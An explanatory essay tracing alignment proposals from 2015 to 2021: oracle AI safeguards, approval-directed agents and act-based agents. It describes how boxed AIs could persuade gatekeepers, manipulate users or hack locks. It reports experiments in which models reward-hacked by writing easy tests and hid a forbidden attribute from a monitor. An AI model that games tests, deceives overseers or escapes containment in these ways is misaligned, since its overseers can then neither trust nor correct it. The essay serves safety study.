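# From oracle AI to automated alignment research: the proposals of 2015–2021

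## The oracle plan and its seven safeguards

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. This becomes harder as systems become more capable. A chess program with a badly chosen goal plays badly, and its programmer can fix it. A superintelligence, a system that reasons and plans far better than people in nearly every field, could go on pursuing a badly chosen goal while its makers tried to stop it. Around 2010 a few philosophers and computer scientists, several of them at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, were asking what sort of advanced system would be the least dangerous to build first, though nobody knew how to build any of the candidates. A frequent suggestion was an oracle, a system that affects the world only by answering questions.

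### Oracle, genie and sovereign

The name came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum that hosted much of the early discussion. In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom set the oracle beside two other kinds of system. A genie takes a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and works toward broad aims that may lie far in the future. (The same chapter covers tools, programs that are not agents at all, an idea that came back in 2019 with comprehensive AI services.)

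Suppose a hospital needs a drug against a resistant infection. An oracle would describe a molecule, and chemists would decide whether to make it. A genie, on command, would synthesise the drug, run the trials and stop. A sovereign with the standing aim of reducing disease would itself choose which infection to treat, and then move on to another.

The kinds are not sharply distinct. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace reports Bostrom's view that each kind could more or less emulate the others. For instance, if people carry out an oracle's every answer without thinking, the oracle is in effect a genie that acts through them. Grace suggests that the kinds differ in how far the system acts on preferences of its own and in how much say people continue to have in what it does. Bostrom judged a genie more dangerous than an oracle because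 a genie acts in the world, and anyone who wanted to confine one securely would do better to deny it that access and ask it for blueprints.

### Why an oracle first

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines the idea at length and concludes that an oracle is probably safer than a system free to act, though still dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues for starting with oracles. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, environmentalists or religious believers built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, they would have to build in most of their own values, and the other groups would object. Yet all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle, as one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the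 shortest program that produces a given thing, as a rough measure of difficulty. Human values need a long description and a safe oracle a short one, so by this measure safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle. He told readers not to take the measure too literally.

The argument is about how much designers must specify. It leaves open whether anyone can make a system follow even a short specification, and the critics had a point there. LessWrong's entry summarises a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey, in which a goal-directed oracle still affects the world through its questions and answers, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. A team able to guarantee that could build a safe autonomous system instead. Armstrong conceded nearly as much for the strictest case, saying that a team that could design a provably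 friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI of any kind. Agreeing on what a safe oracle is also does not settle who may question it, and Bostrom noted that its owners might misuse an oracle that worked perfectly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on alignment, had made an earlier and more radical objection in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued, against a common assumption, that even a system that only answers questions needs something like a goal, because correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers and something has to steer the search toward them. More computing power and more data would help any such search, so in the extreme case an oracle would convert all the matter around it into computers to answer one question more reliably. The argument is informal, and it applies most strongly to a system that is rewarded for correct answers however it gets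 them. Several of the safeguards below try to limit how the system can get those answers.

An oracle might also help with the harder problem of building safe systems that act. Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from its owners', and Grace pointed her readers to a post on how to use an unfriendly AI by Paul Christiano, whose proposals were influential in the following years. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to get such help. Users give the oracle a list of research projects and ask which will succeed. They fund the one it names and another chosen at random from the list, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective, so nobody needs to define good research in advance. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask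 an oracle, and one of his examples was which AI safety projects to fund out of a million.

### Limits on what comes out

Of the many precautions proposed for oracles, seven matter for the proposals that came later: answers only, confinement, narrow output, reset, counterfactual scoring, random checking and comparison of separate oracles. This list combines precautions from several papers, mostly Armstrong's two, and omits some measures he discussed, such as honey-pots, which are forbidden prizes left within the system's reach to test its obedience. Armstrong thought honey-pots were valuable early in development but nearly worthless against a system clever enough to recognise the trap.

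The *answers only* safeguard defines an oracle. The system outputs answers and humans decide what to do with them, so a harmful plan needs a person to carry it out, and that person can refuse. But the system might persuade them not to. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 with what he called the AI-box experiment. He played a boxed AI, and volunteers played the gatekeeper, each with a $10 reward for keeping him in. Using argument alone, he persuaded three of the five gatekeepers to let him out. Five informal games for $10 are weak evidence of how often a trained guard with real responsibilities would give in. They do refute the claim that no one would, even though the AI in these games had only human intelligence.

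*Confinement* removes the oracle's network access, manipulators and every other physical means of acting on the world. Armstrong pictured a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker, perhaps surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. He preferred simple barriers because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light but could not break down a wall without limbs. Confinement blocks physical escape, including any scheme that depends on a factory or a laboratory, but it does not restrict what the oracle writes on the screen.

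*Narrow output* limits what the oracle can say. Armstrong's strictest version lets it answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle generalises this. Its designers list the permitted answers and check that none of them could lead to the oracle's release. If they want more general answers, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, which leaves no room for a long persuasive argument or a piece of hostile code.

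An answer chosen from 1,024 (2^10) fixed options carries 10 bits, too few to hold an argument. But 100 such answers carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary computer text, enough for a short instruction or a web address. The three-way answer carries about 1.6 bits, so 100 of those carry fewer than 160 bits, which is safer but much less informative. Designers therefore have to guess how many bits are dangerous to human readers, since nobody has measured this. Even a one-bit answer can be harmful through its content. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke advised asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

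*Reset* returns the system to its starting state after each question and rewards it for that question alone. This is meant to prevent a slow plan in which each of those 100 answers is harmless but together they cause harm. When the oracle answers question 1, it gains nothing from question 100, so it has no reason to prepare for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke called this episodic reward crucial to the low-bandwidth design.

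They also showed how it fails. Suppose the longest safe message is 5 bits and the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Users could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. Otherwise, the two oracles have a joint interest in the outcome and may produce halves that are safe separately but dangerous when combined. Users therefore have to wait until the reward for one question is settled before asking the next, which could take a year for a research project. Resetting the machine also does not erase the notes its readers have kept.

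### Counterfactual scoring

An oracle that is rewarded when its predictions come true can earn reward by making them come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that this problem is worse when the oracle can choose its wording, because it can pick, from many accurate-sounding answers, one whose wording will make it come true. When people ask about future dangers, they want a forecast that leads them to prevent the danger, which makes the forecast wrong.

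Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to grade the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random event, which they call an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value of the quantity in question, S is a score for accuracy, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle does best on average by reporting its honest expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one.

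This example uses numbers from the paper's experiment. Investors want to know the profit of a company that would earn 6 if no forecast were published. If a forecast is published, the company instead earns 70 per cent of that 6 plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. After the oracle gives its prediction, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a random draw erases it.

In the 99 cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before the investors read its answer. In the remaining case nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the company reports its profit, and gives the oracle its score as its reward. An ordinary oracle, graded on published answers, could make a self-fulfilling prophecy of 10.5 and be exactly right, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from this answer, because the company earns 6 when the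 answer goes unread. An answer of 10.5 then scores −20.25, while an answer of 6 scores zero, the best possible score. The oracle also gains nothing from a message designed to persuade the investors to free it, since it gets zero if they read the message and a bad score if they do not.

The answer that maximises reward is thus the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This makes published answers less accurate. The investors see a prediction of 6, and the company goes on to earn 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 such companies, with feedback only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, where even a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 under these rules. The experiment confirms the algebra in a toy setting, but it doesn't test whether the rules prevent manipulation,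 because a network with a single layer of 128 hidden units is too simple to manipulate anybody.

Other researchers restated the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as a diagram of causes and incentives. The diagram has no path from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the planning world, the model in which the system works out its answer, so people never have to leave a real answer unread.

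Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged that the automatic scorer must be able to find out the truth and must itself resist manipulation. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to test it whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle learns nothing useful. Feedback is also scarce, since at a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, 10,000 questions give the oracle about 100 scored answers to learn from.

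Such an oracle could speed up alignment research by predicting its results. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, published almost a year after the call, gave the prize for counterfactual questions to Wei Dai. In the best entries, the oracle reported what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's ideas was to have it predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The users commit in advance to having people do the work by hand if there is an erasure, and the oracle's prediction is then scored against the result. If there is no erasure, the users can immediately read a prediction of work that would have taken months to write. (Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop", which belongs with approval-directed agents, is a similar idea.) Because the oracle predicts human work, its answers are limited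 by what people could produce and reproduce any mistakes they would make.

### Catching a false answer

The remaining two safeguards are meant to catch the oracle if it lies. In *random checking*, humans verify a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. Armstrong insisted on this order because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might answer only those honestly. He thought that a thousand exhaustively checked answers would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked.

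That is right for an average but less reassuring for a rare event. If all of a thousand sampled answers are correct, the rate of false answers is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 0.3 per cent. Among a million answers, up to about 3,000 could still be false, and a harmful plan may need only one. The method also works only for questions that people could have answered themselves with enough time, so it saves labour but gives no assurance about the questions for which people would most want a superintelligence.

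In *comparison of separate oracles*, several different systems that cannot communicate answer the same question, and people compare the results. No human needs to know the answer. Because there are many possible lies but only one truth, oracles that cannot coordinate will probably agree only if they are honest. Bostrom proposed the same check in *Superintelligence*, with oracles that run on different code. The check is weaker when the oracles are similar. Armstrong required them to be quite different, preferably with different motivations unknown to one another, but two systems from the same laboratory may well share the same code, data and reason to lie.

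The check also interferes with counterfactual scoring. Suppose an erasure hides one oracle's answer, and its users ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer. The first oracle can anticipate this, and its best prediction then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore ruled out asking again after an erasure. Using both safeguards would require a single random event that hid all the answers together.

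### What counted against the plan

Armstrong found his own survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". He still held that oracles were strictly safer than general AIs, and that there were strong grounds for steering research toward them. But he listed three ways an oracle could do harm from inside a perfect box. It could persuade each listener with an offer fitted to their weaknesses, and good character would not protect them, since the offer might be a world without poverty, war or disease. It could supply designs for brilliant technology with a flaw that no one could detect. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

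The seven safeguards cover these risks unevenly. Narrow output and counterfactual scoring both bear on persuasion. Random checking is useless against a flawed design if the flaw is undetectable, and narrow output prevents flawed designs only by forbidding all designs. Dependence does not require deception, since a perfectly honest oracle would produce it fastest, and none of the safeguards addresses it.

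The plan also had practical drawbacks. A passive machine does nothing until someone asks, and what it achieves depends on how fast people can read, understand and act. Grace described these drawbacks for any system that waits for human instructions and consent. A daily check might cause little delay, but requiring a person to understand every internal decision could make the system very slow, and the need for human attention might limit how many such systems were in use. She added that these drawbacks could be small compared with an averted catastrophe and still leave closely overseen systems unable to compete with autonomous ones. She also questioned whether people would understand the plans they were shown. A short description of a plan leaves out almost everything about its consequences, so the system has to identify which details would trouble its reader. If it is wrong about the reader's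 values, it cannot reliably choose what to mention.

A narrower oracle avoids some of these problems but loses most of its usefulness. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, gives the example of a machine that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but finds no way "to use that capability to save the world".

Armstrong expected further progress to come mainly from work on the oracle's motivation, since people already had a good idea of how to confine it. To shape that motivation, he considered training the system on human feedback, so that it would learn concepts no programmer could write down. He thought developers were likely to do this, but he recognized that such a system would also learn which responses people reward, and so get practice in social engineering.

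## Approval-directed agents, 2014–2015

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, went further than training an oracle on human feedback and proposed an agent that chooses every action by predicting what a person would think of it. He announced the idea in *Recent AI safety work* as a way to build useful agents without goals, and explained it in a December 2014 essay that survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. Unlike an oracle, such an agent acts without waiting for people to carry out its answers. Its actions still depend on human judgment, but it usually predicts that judgment instead of asking for it.

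### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. An overseer is the person, sometimes helped by AI, whose judgment trains or directs the system. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that win, while Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would judge to be good. Arthur won't play a brilliant sacrifice that looks like a blunder to Hugh however long he studies it. Arthur also won't play a move that Hugh would admire if Arthur can't tell that he would. Christiano describes the resulting limit as the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

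Christiano argues that Arthur could outdo Hugh, and so be worth building, because the Hugh in the procedure is largely hypothetical. The real Hugh can rest while many Arthurs work. The imagined Hugh can spend days on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next instead of rating the final move. Billions of these small decisions, each sensible to Hugh, could add up to play far better than his own.

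In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Hugh's most important assistant in rating Arthur's actions is Arthur. Christiano defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if, instead of taking the action, Arthur asked him to rate it. Hugh may consult Arthur before he replies. That second Arthur also answers to Hugh, who may consult a third, so the definition involves an infinite regress. In practice, the regress unfolds over time. An untrained Arthur gives Hugh little help, but it becomes a better assistant as it learns from his ratings, so later ratings come from a more capable pair. Christiano later built this into a training scheme called ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification.

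One reader asked how Arthur would differ from an upload, a working computer copy of Hugh's mind. Christiano replied, in the discussion under *Recent AI safety work*, that Arthur doesn't simulate Hugh, just as a goal-directed agent doesn't simulate the universe. Arthur only predicts Hugh, and the predictions can be poor, so people could build a crude Arthur right away, even though they couldn't upload a person.

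### Why a mistake might do little harm

An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because its makers would stop it if they found out. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully" instead. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people soon notice the problem unless Hugh has approved of concealing it. If Arthur turns out cleverer than anyone expected, the extra ability is wasted, because Arthur can't use it on plans that Hugh would not endorse.

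A year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano extended the argument to corrigibility, the disposition to help overseers understand, correct and shut down a system. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI considers dismantling its user's brain to learn what the user wants. Arthur needs little insight to predict that the user would object. Likewise, if Arthur believes it could serve its user better by staying on, but the user would reward shutting down, it shuts down. Christiano admitted that this does not explain how a reasoner should doubt itself, since Arthur is cautious only because it leaves the question to its overseer.

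In the same essay, Christiano argues that actions are much easier to judge than futures. Judging how good a future is might require settling every open question about what people value, whereas Hugh can judge an action knowing only what Arthur knows. In Christiano's example, Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To judge the choice, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think.

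This makes the overseer's task feasible only if Hugh can access what Arthur knows. Christiano treated that as one of the key open questions and later called it informed oversight. The claim of graceful failure also has a gap, because its central example is a careless Hugh whose errors have nothing to do with Arthur. An agent that searches for the highest rating will also tend to find the actions that Hugh overrates.

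### Three ways to build Arthur

Christiano imagined a black box that did the hard part of AI and asked what code would turn it into Arthur. He considered three kinds of box.

The easiest box to use is a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The program queries it for the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give action *a* if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It repeats the query for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The box is an oracle, and the loop around it makes it an agent. Bostrom had observed that an oracle becomes a genie when people carry out its every answer; here a few lines of code do so. To get a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to describe one in the query. The loop can't handle many options, though. If a 100-bit string describes each action, the loop needs about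 10^30 queries.

At the other extreme is a module that assigns probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", so the programmer has to define Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano had written such definitions and was hesitant about them, but he was encouraged that even this case was not hopeless. He expected real systems to fall between the extremes and to share some human concepts, with varying reliability.

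Christiano was least comfortable with the version that learns only from examples. At each step, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate every action and takes the one with the highest prediction. Hugh can go back at any time and enter a rating for any past action, including one that Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its model. Christiano compared this with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, which would try to control the channel through which its reward arrives. Arthur only predicts what Hugh will enter, if he enters anything, and makes no effort to change it. Christiano pointed out that this leaves a loophole, because what Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now. Of the three versions, this one is the closest to how developers now train AI systems, but Christiano would not have used it when the stakes were high.

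### The bridge

Arthur's behaviour depends on how Hugh rates actions, whichever box Arthur uses. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

In 99 cases out of 100 the bridge holds and crossing is best, so crossing has an expected rating of 0.99. The detour is best only if the bridge would fall, so its expected rating is 0.01. Arthur drives across, and would do so at any risk below 50 per cent, because under Hugh's rule an action's expected rating depends only on how likely it is to be best, not on how bad the outcome is otherwise.

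Christiano suggested two corrections. Hugh can rate an action by whether it was the best choice given what Arthur knew, so that crossing gets a 1 only if Arthur had established that the bridge was safe. Or his ratings can reflect how good or bad each outcome is. For instance, he might give a safe crossing 1, a crossing that ends in the river 0, and the detour 0.995 whatever the state of the bridge. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. The detour's rating is 0.005 below 1 because it takes longer, and Arthur will now cross only if the risk is below 0.5 per cent.

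Christiano thought that Hugh should probably make both corrections. The first requires Hugh to know what Arthur believed. The second requires great precision when a disaster is far worse than a delay. If falling into the river is 100,000 times as bad as the detour, the detour's rating has to be 0.99999, and Arthur must predict Hugh's rating to the fifth decimal place.

### A human who is almost never asked

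In the scheme described so far, Hugh might never rate anything. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a way to consult him occasionally. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001 per cent. If it comes up heads, the system consults a person. Either way, it predicts the feedback the person would give if the coin came up heads, and acts on the prediction. A thousand machines that each made 100 decisions a day would need about one consultation a day in total, and the person could spend hours on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, backed the idea. Its *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to Christiano.

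Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that the human in charge would also have made. A weak predictor may miss things that a person would catch, but it doesn't have different preferences. Yudkowsky doubted that small errors stay small. In a comment on Arbital at the end of 2015, he imagined an important remark that a human would make about once in 100 rounds of commands. In any one round the human probably wouldn't make it, so a system that always acts on the most likely prediction would go through all 100 rounds without the remark, which could be catastrophic. He expected Christiano to answer that by the hundredth round, a good predictor would be nearly certain that the human would make the remark.

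The scheme closely resembles counterfactual scoring, where an oracle earns reward only if a random erasure hides its answer. In both, a rare random event produces the feedback, and the system always behaves as if that event had happened. Wei Dai made the connection explicit in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), which explains that an erasure makes the current case a training example.

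However, when there is no erasure, people read the oracle's answer and decide what to do, whereas Christiano's system acts on its prediction immediately. The oracle's score comes from a measurable fact, such as a company's profit, and the predictor's from a person's opinion. Most importantly, nobody reads the oracle answers that are scored, because they are erased. Dai's version preserves this by having people answer the question without seeing the system's answer. But if Hugh has to rate an action that Arthur proposes, he has to look at it.

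Because the coin is tossed after the system has decided, its training cases are a fair sample of all its cases. Christiano argued in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that if the learner can't predict which cases will be selected, good behaviour on reviewed cases guarantees good behaviour on the others. Like Armstrong's random checks, this offers little protection against rare disasters. With one review per 100,000 decisions, a failure that occurs once in a million decisions would be reviewed about once in 100 billion decisions.

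Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns all this into a procedure that Christiano thought programmers could already write, if not make work well. It uses two independent learners, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. With 99 per cent probability the system takes it, and nobody checks.
2. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, B decides whether to challenge the action. If it doesn't, B scores zero and the system takes the action.
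3. If B challenges, a human operator examines the proposal. She gives A +1 or −1 for its quality, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
4. The system does not take the challenged action, and A proposes another.

B gains by challenging whenever it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree. A receives a score only when B challenges, so it learns to act as if B will challenge every proposal. The operator can call on more agents of the same kind and must use them to look for faults. These assistants are more cautious because all their actions go through the second step.

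Christiano hoped that such a system could do any task that other AI systems could, without using many more resources. For this to work, the learners had to explain their choices nearly as well as they could make them, and the operator and her assistants had to be able to judge the explanations. He acknowledged that this would be difficult. It is much easier to train a drone to fly well than to train it to explain each movement of its motors.

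### Objections and replies

Reading A's proposals may be dangerous, because A is trained to propose whatever the operator will approve of, and a sufficiently capable A might find a proposal that distorts her judgment as soon as she reads it. Christiano reported that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. He replied that the incentive to manipulate applies only to the actions that a human sees, not to those the system carries out. That is true, but the scores given to the actions she sees shape all the others. His main protection was the operator's assistants, who would include systems almost as capable as A and could rebut a deceptive argument. He was less sure about attacks that leave no time for a rebuttal, such as a threat or a break-in to her computer. He had earlier recommended a "watchdog", a less intelligent program that filters A's messages before she reads them,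 but he withdrew the recommendation because A might learn to communicate with the filter.

*The designers might specify the wrong overseer.* If the ratings Arthur predicts come from someone hostile to Hugh, that overseer will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh until it is too late for him to object. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a mistaken description of Hugh would probably not happen to describe a different person of equal intelligence. He saw two ways it could happen in the version that learns from examples. An intruder might enter false ratings, and Arthur might anticipate them and change his behavior before they arrived. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates him in order to influence Arthur.

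Predicting Hugh's approval is hard, and Arthur may pursue goals of its own in order to do it well. Christiano proposed applying the approval rule to Arthur's internal calculations too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. This Arthur would not look for flaws in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. A program can't check for approval before every basic step, such as copying a number, so the regress has to end somewhere. But goal-directed programs also rest on basic instructions that have no goals.

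This reply assumes that the builders can organise the agent's internal workings. In 2014 Christiano conceded that it would fail if they found their agent by a blind search that tested candidates only on their behaviour. A candidate that received high ratings in every test might care about something else, just as evolution selected people for having children without making them want as many as possible. He thought such a search was unlikely, but today's large models come from a process much like it. He later changed his mind and worked on producing approval-directed agents through that kind of training.

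### Later tests

A decade later a team at Google DeepMind tested a relative of the idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite Christiano's essay as a similar conceptual target, which they formalise. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes an agent choose the action with the highest total of present and expected later rewards. Their method instead maximises

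r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off in a later step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and so earned high rewards for bad programs. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on independent tests. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, where a monitor missed it.

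The cheating returned when the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on what happened after the action. This is a warning about letting Hugh judge with hindsight, as Christiano had allowed. The experiments were small, with two language tasks of two steps each and a third task on a grid, and none involved an agent smarter than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues show mathematically that their agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They also accept some loss of performance. For example, an agent trained on approval would probably never have learned the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues credit Christiano for approval feedback and warn that a highly powerful agent could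 still exploit it.

The idea also has a defender who rejects Christiano's later methods. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) compares Arthur with a man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values it. The man won't trick his hero into thinking he is honest, because as soon as he considers it, he imagines his hero objecting. If Arthur judges its plans by what Hugh thinks now, a plan to brainwash Hugh likewise scores badly, even if the brainwashed Hugh would be pleased. The essay leaves two problems open. An agent makes far too many plans for people to inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, which may judge plans differently from the real one. And neither Hugh nor the stand-in can judge a plan that depends on science Hugh has never heard of.

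### What became of the safeguards

Christiano dropped three of the seven safeguards outright. He dropped *answers only* because Arthur takes actions, few of which people see. He dropped *confinement* because an agent that buys assets or drives a car needs access to the world. He also dropped *narrow output*, since A may propose any string of bits and only B, which chooses whether to challenge, has a narrow channel.

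Christiano kept only part of *reset*. Each action gets a separate score, so Arthur has no reason to prepare for the next one, but Arthur keeps its memory and may even write notes for itself. *Counterfactual scoring* is also weaker. Feedback still depends on a rare random event, and the system never carries out the action that earns the score, but a human now reads that action, which the erasures were meant to prevent. *Comparison of separate oracles* remains only as the contest between A and B. Christiano calls them independent, but he doesn't require different designs or prevent them from communicating.

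Random checking is the only safeguard Christiano kept in full. Armstrong had wanted to use it to audit a finished system, whereas Christiano used it to produce the training signal.

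## Act-based agents and the dispute over their robustness, 2015–2017

Besides agents guided by human approval, Christiano was considering agents that imitate their user and agents that infer what their user prefers. None of these agents pursues a long-term goal. Christiano noticed that they all rely on the user's short-term preferences about what the agent does, and he called them act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky.

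An *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would approve of most. An *imitation learner* takes the action its user would tell it to take. A *narrow value learner* learns what its user prefers in the matter at hand and acts on that. Suppose the user needs a flight to Lisbon. The imitation learner books the flight the user would have named, so it never finds one the user wouldn't have thought of. The approval-directed agent can consider a route through an unfamiliar airport, and books it if the user would rate it highest after looking into it. The narrow value learner has noticed that the user avoids early starts and pays for legroom, and chooses a flight that fits those preferences. None of the three tries to manage the user's career, even though the trip is for work.

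"Short-term" here describes what the preference is about, not how quickly the user forms it. An act-based agent aims to satisfy the user's short-term preferences on reflection, meaning what the user would want to happen next after thinking about it for a long time. One reader illustrated this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests without searching ahead, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations.

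### Where "narrow" ends

Christiano also used chess to show that preferences range from narrow to broad. A player whose machine is choosing a move may think that castling looks best. He may also want, in order of increasing breadth, to keep his bishop, to win the game, to have people respect his research team for winning, and to live a fulfilling life. He could also have narrower preferences about each step of the machine's thinking, such as which line to examine next.

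A machine that acts on the preference for castling can do little harm if it has misread the player, but one that acts on the preference for respect might decide that sabotaging a rival team would work better than any chess move. Christiano thought the narrow end of the series was safer, but he could not say exactly where the narrow end stopped. He did not know which of the many differences along the series mattered, at what scale errors stop being harmless, or at what scale a machine could learn the preferences at all.

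### Why a rough model might be enough

Christiano's case for act-based agents was that they tolerate mistakes about what people want. The argument has three steps.

1. A very crude model of people is enough to predict that the user would not approve of being killed, would not order it, and would not prefer it. This covers all three kinds of agent. A catastrophe therefore requires either a gross error about people or a fault in the underlying design.
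2. A model that is wrong but close to right still gets some general behaviour right, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them.
3. An agent that asks and doesn't manipulate will receive corrections, so its model improves. Christiano pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours, all of which lead to the centre in the long run.

The first step is the most secure. The argument depends mostly on the second, which assumes that errors about people are scattered around the truth and are not the kind that an intelligent system would seek out.

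Christiano acknowledged that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user, and he thought this was roughly why it was robust. If people can't understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. The user therefore has to be something like the agent's intellectual peer. Christiano thought this was less demanding than it sounds, because the user would have the same extra time and AI assistance as Hugh, and could also delegate the judging to trusted people, as computer users already do with engineers at Google. He wanted the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when people would have better ideas about AI than his.

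### Obvious to whom?

Yudkowsky objected to the first step. As Christiano reported the objection, a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). The system would have to fill in what people value and how they reason about chance. If it got these slightly wrong, it might calculate that killing its users was the best action, predict that they would approve, and kill them.

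Christiano was unconvinced, arguing that the prediction is absurdly bad to a human, so what matters is how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error. He acknowledged that the error might look obvious only because humans are good at predicting humans.

Yudkowsky thought that was the problem, and he gave an example in a discussion with Christiano. A person can look inside ten barrels and a machine can't. The first nine barrels hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the machine predicts "red" again. The person finds the mistake absurd, though it was a reasonable guess from the machine's evidence. The barrels stand for parts of human judgment that earlier cases never revealed, such as how someone would respond to a new kind of threat. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to keep consulting real people.

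Christiano replied that most such errors would be regrettable but not malignant. If a machine knows that human values are the things humans want, then misjudging some of them leads it to do something its users dislike, and they tell it so. He later added that judging whether somebody is being misled is easier than devising a good deception, and not just for humans. A machine clever enough to deceive its user should therefore be able to predict that the user would object. This argument is plausible for ordinary lies but weaker for the barrels, where the machine lacks the relevant evidence however clever it is.

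### The highest-rated action

A machine could also predict people well and still cause a disaster. Ryan Carey, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that actions close to good ones may well be good if the agent draws them from the things people actually do. But if it searches for the best-scoring action, it will tend to find extreme cases that nobody foresaw.

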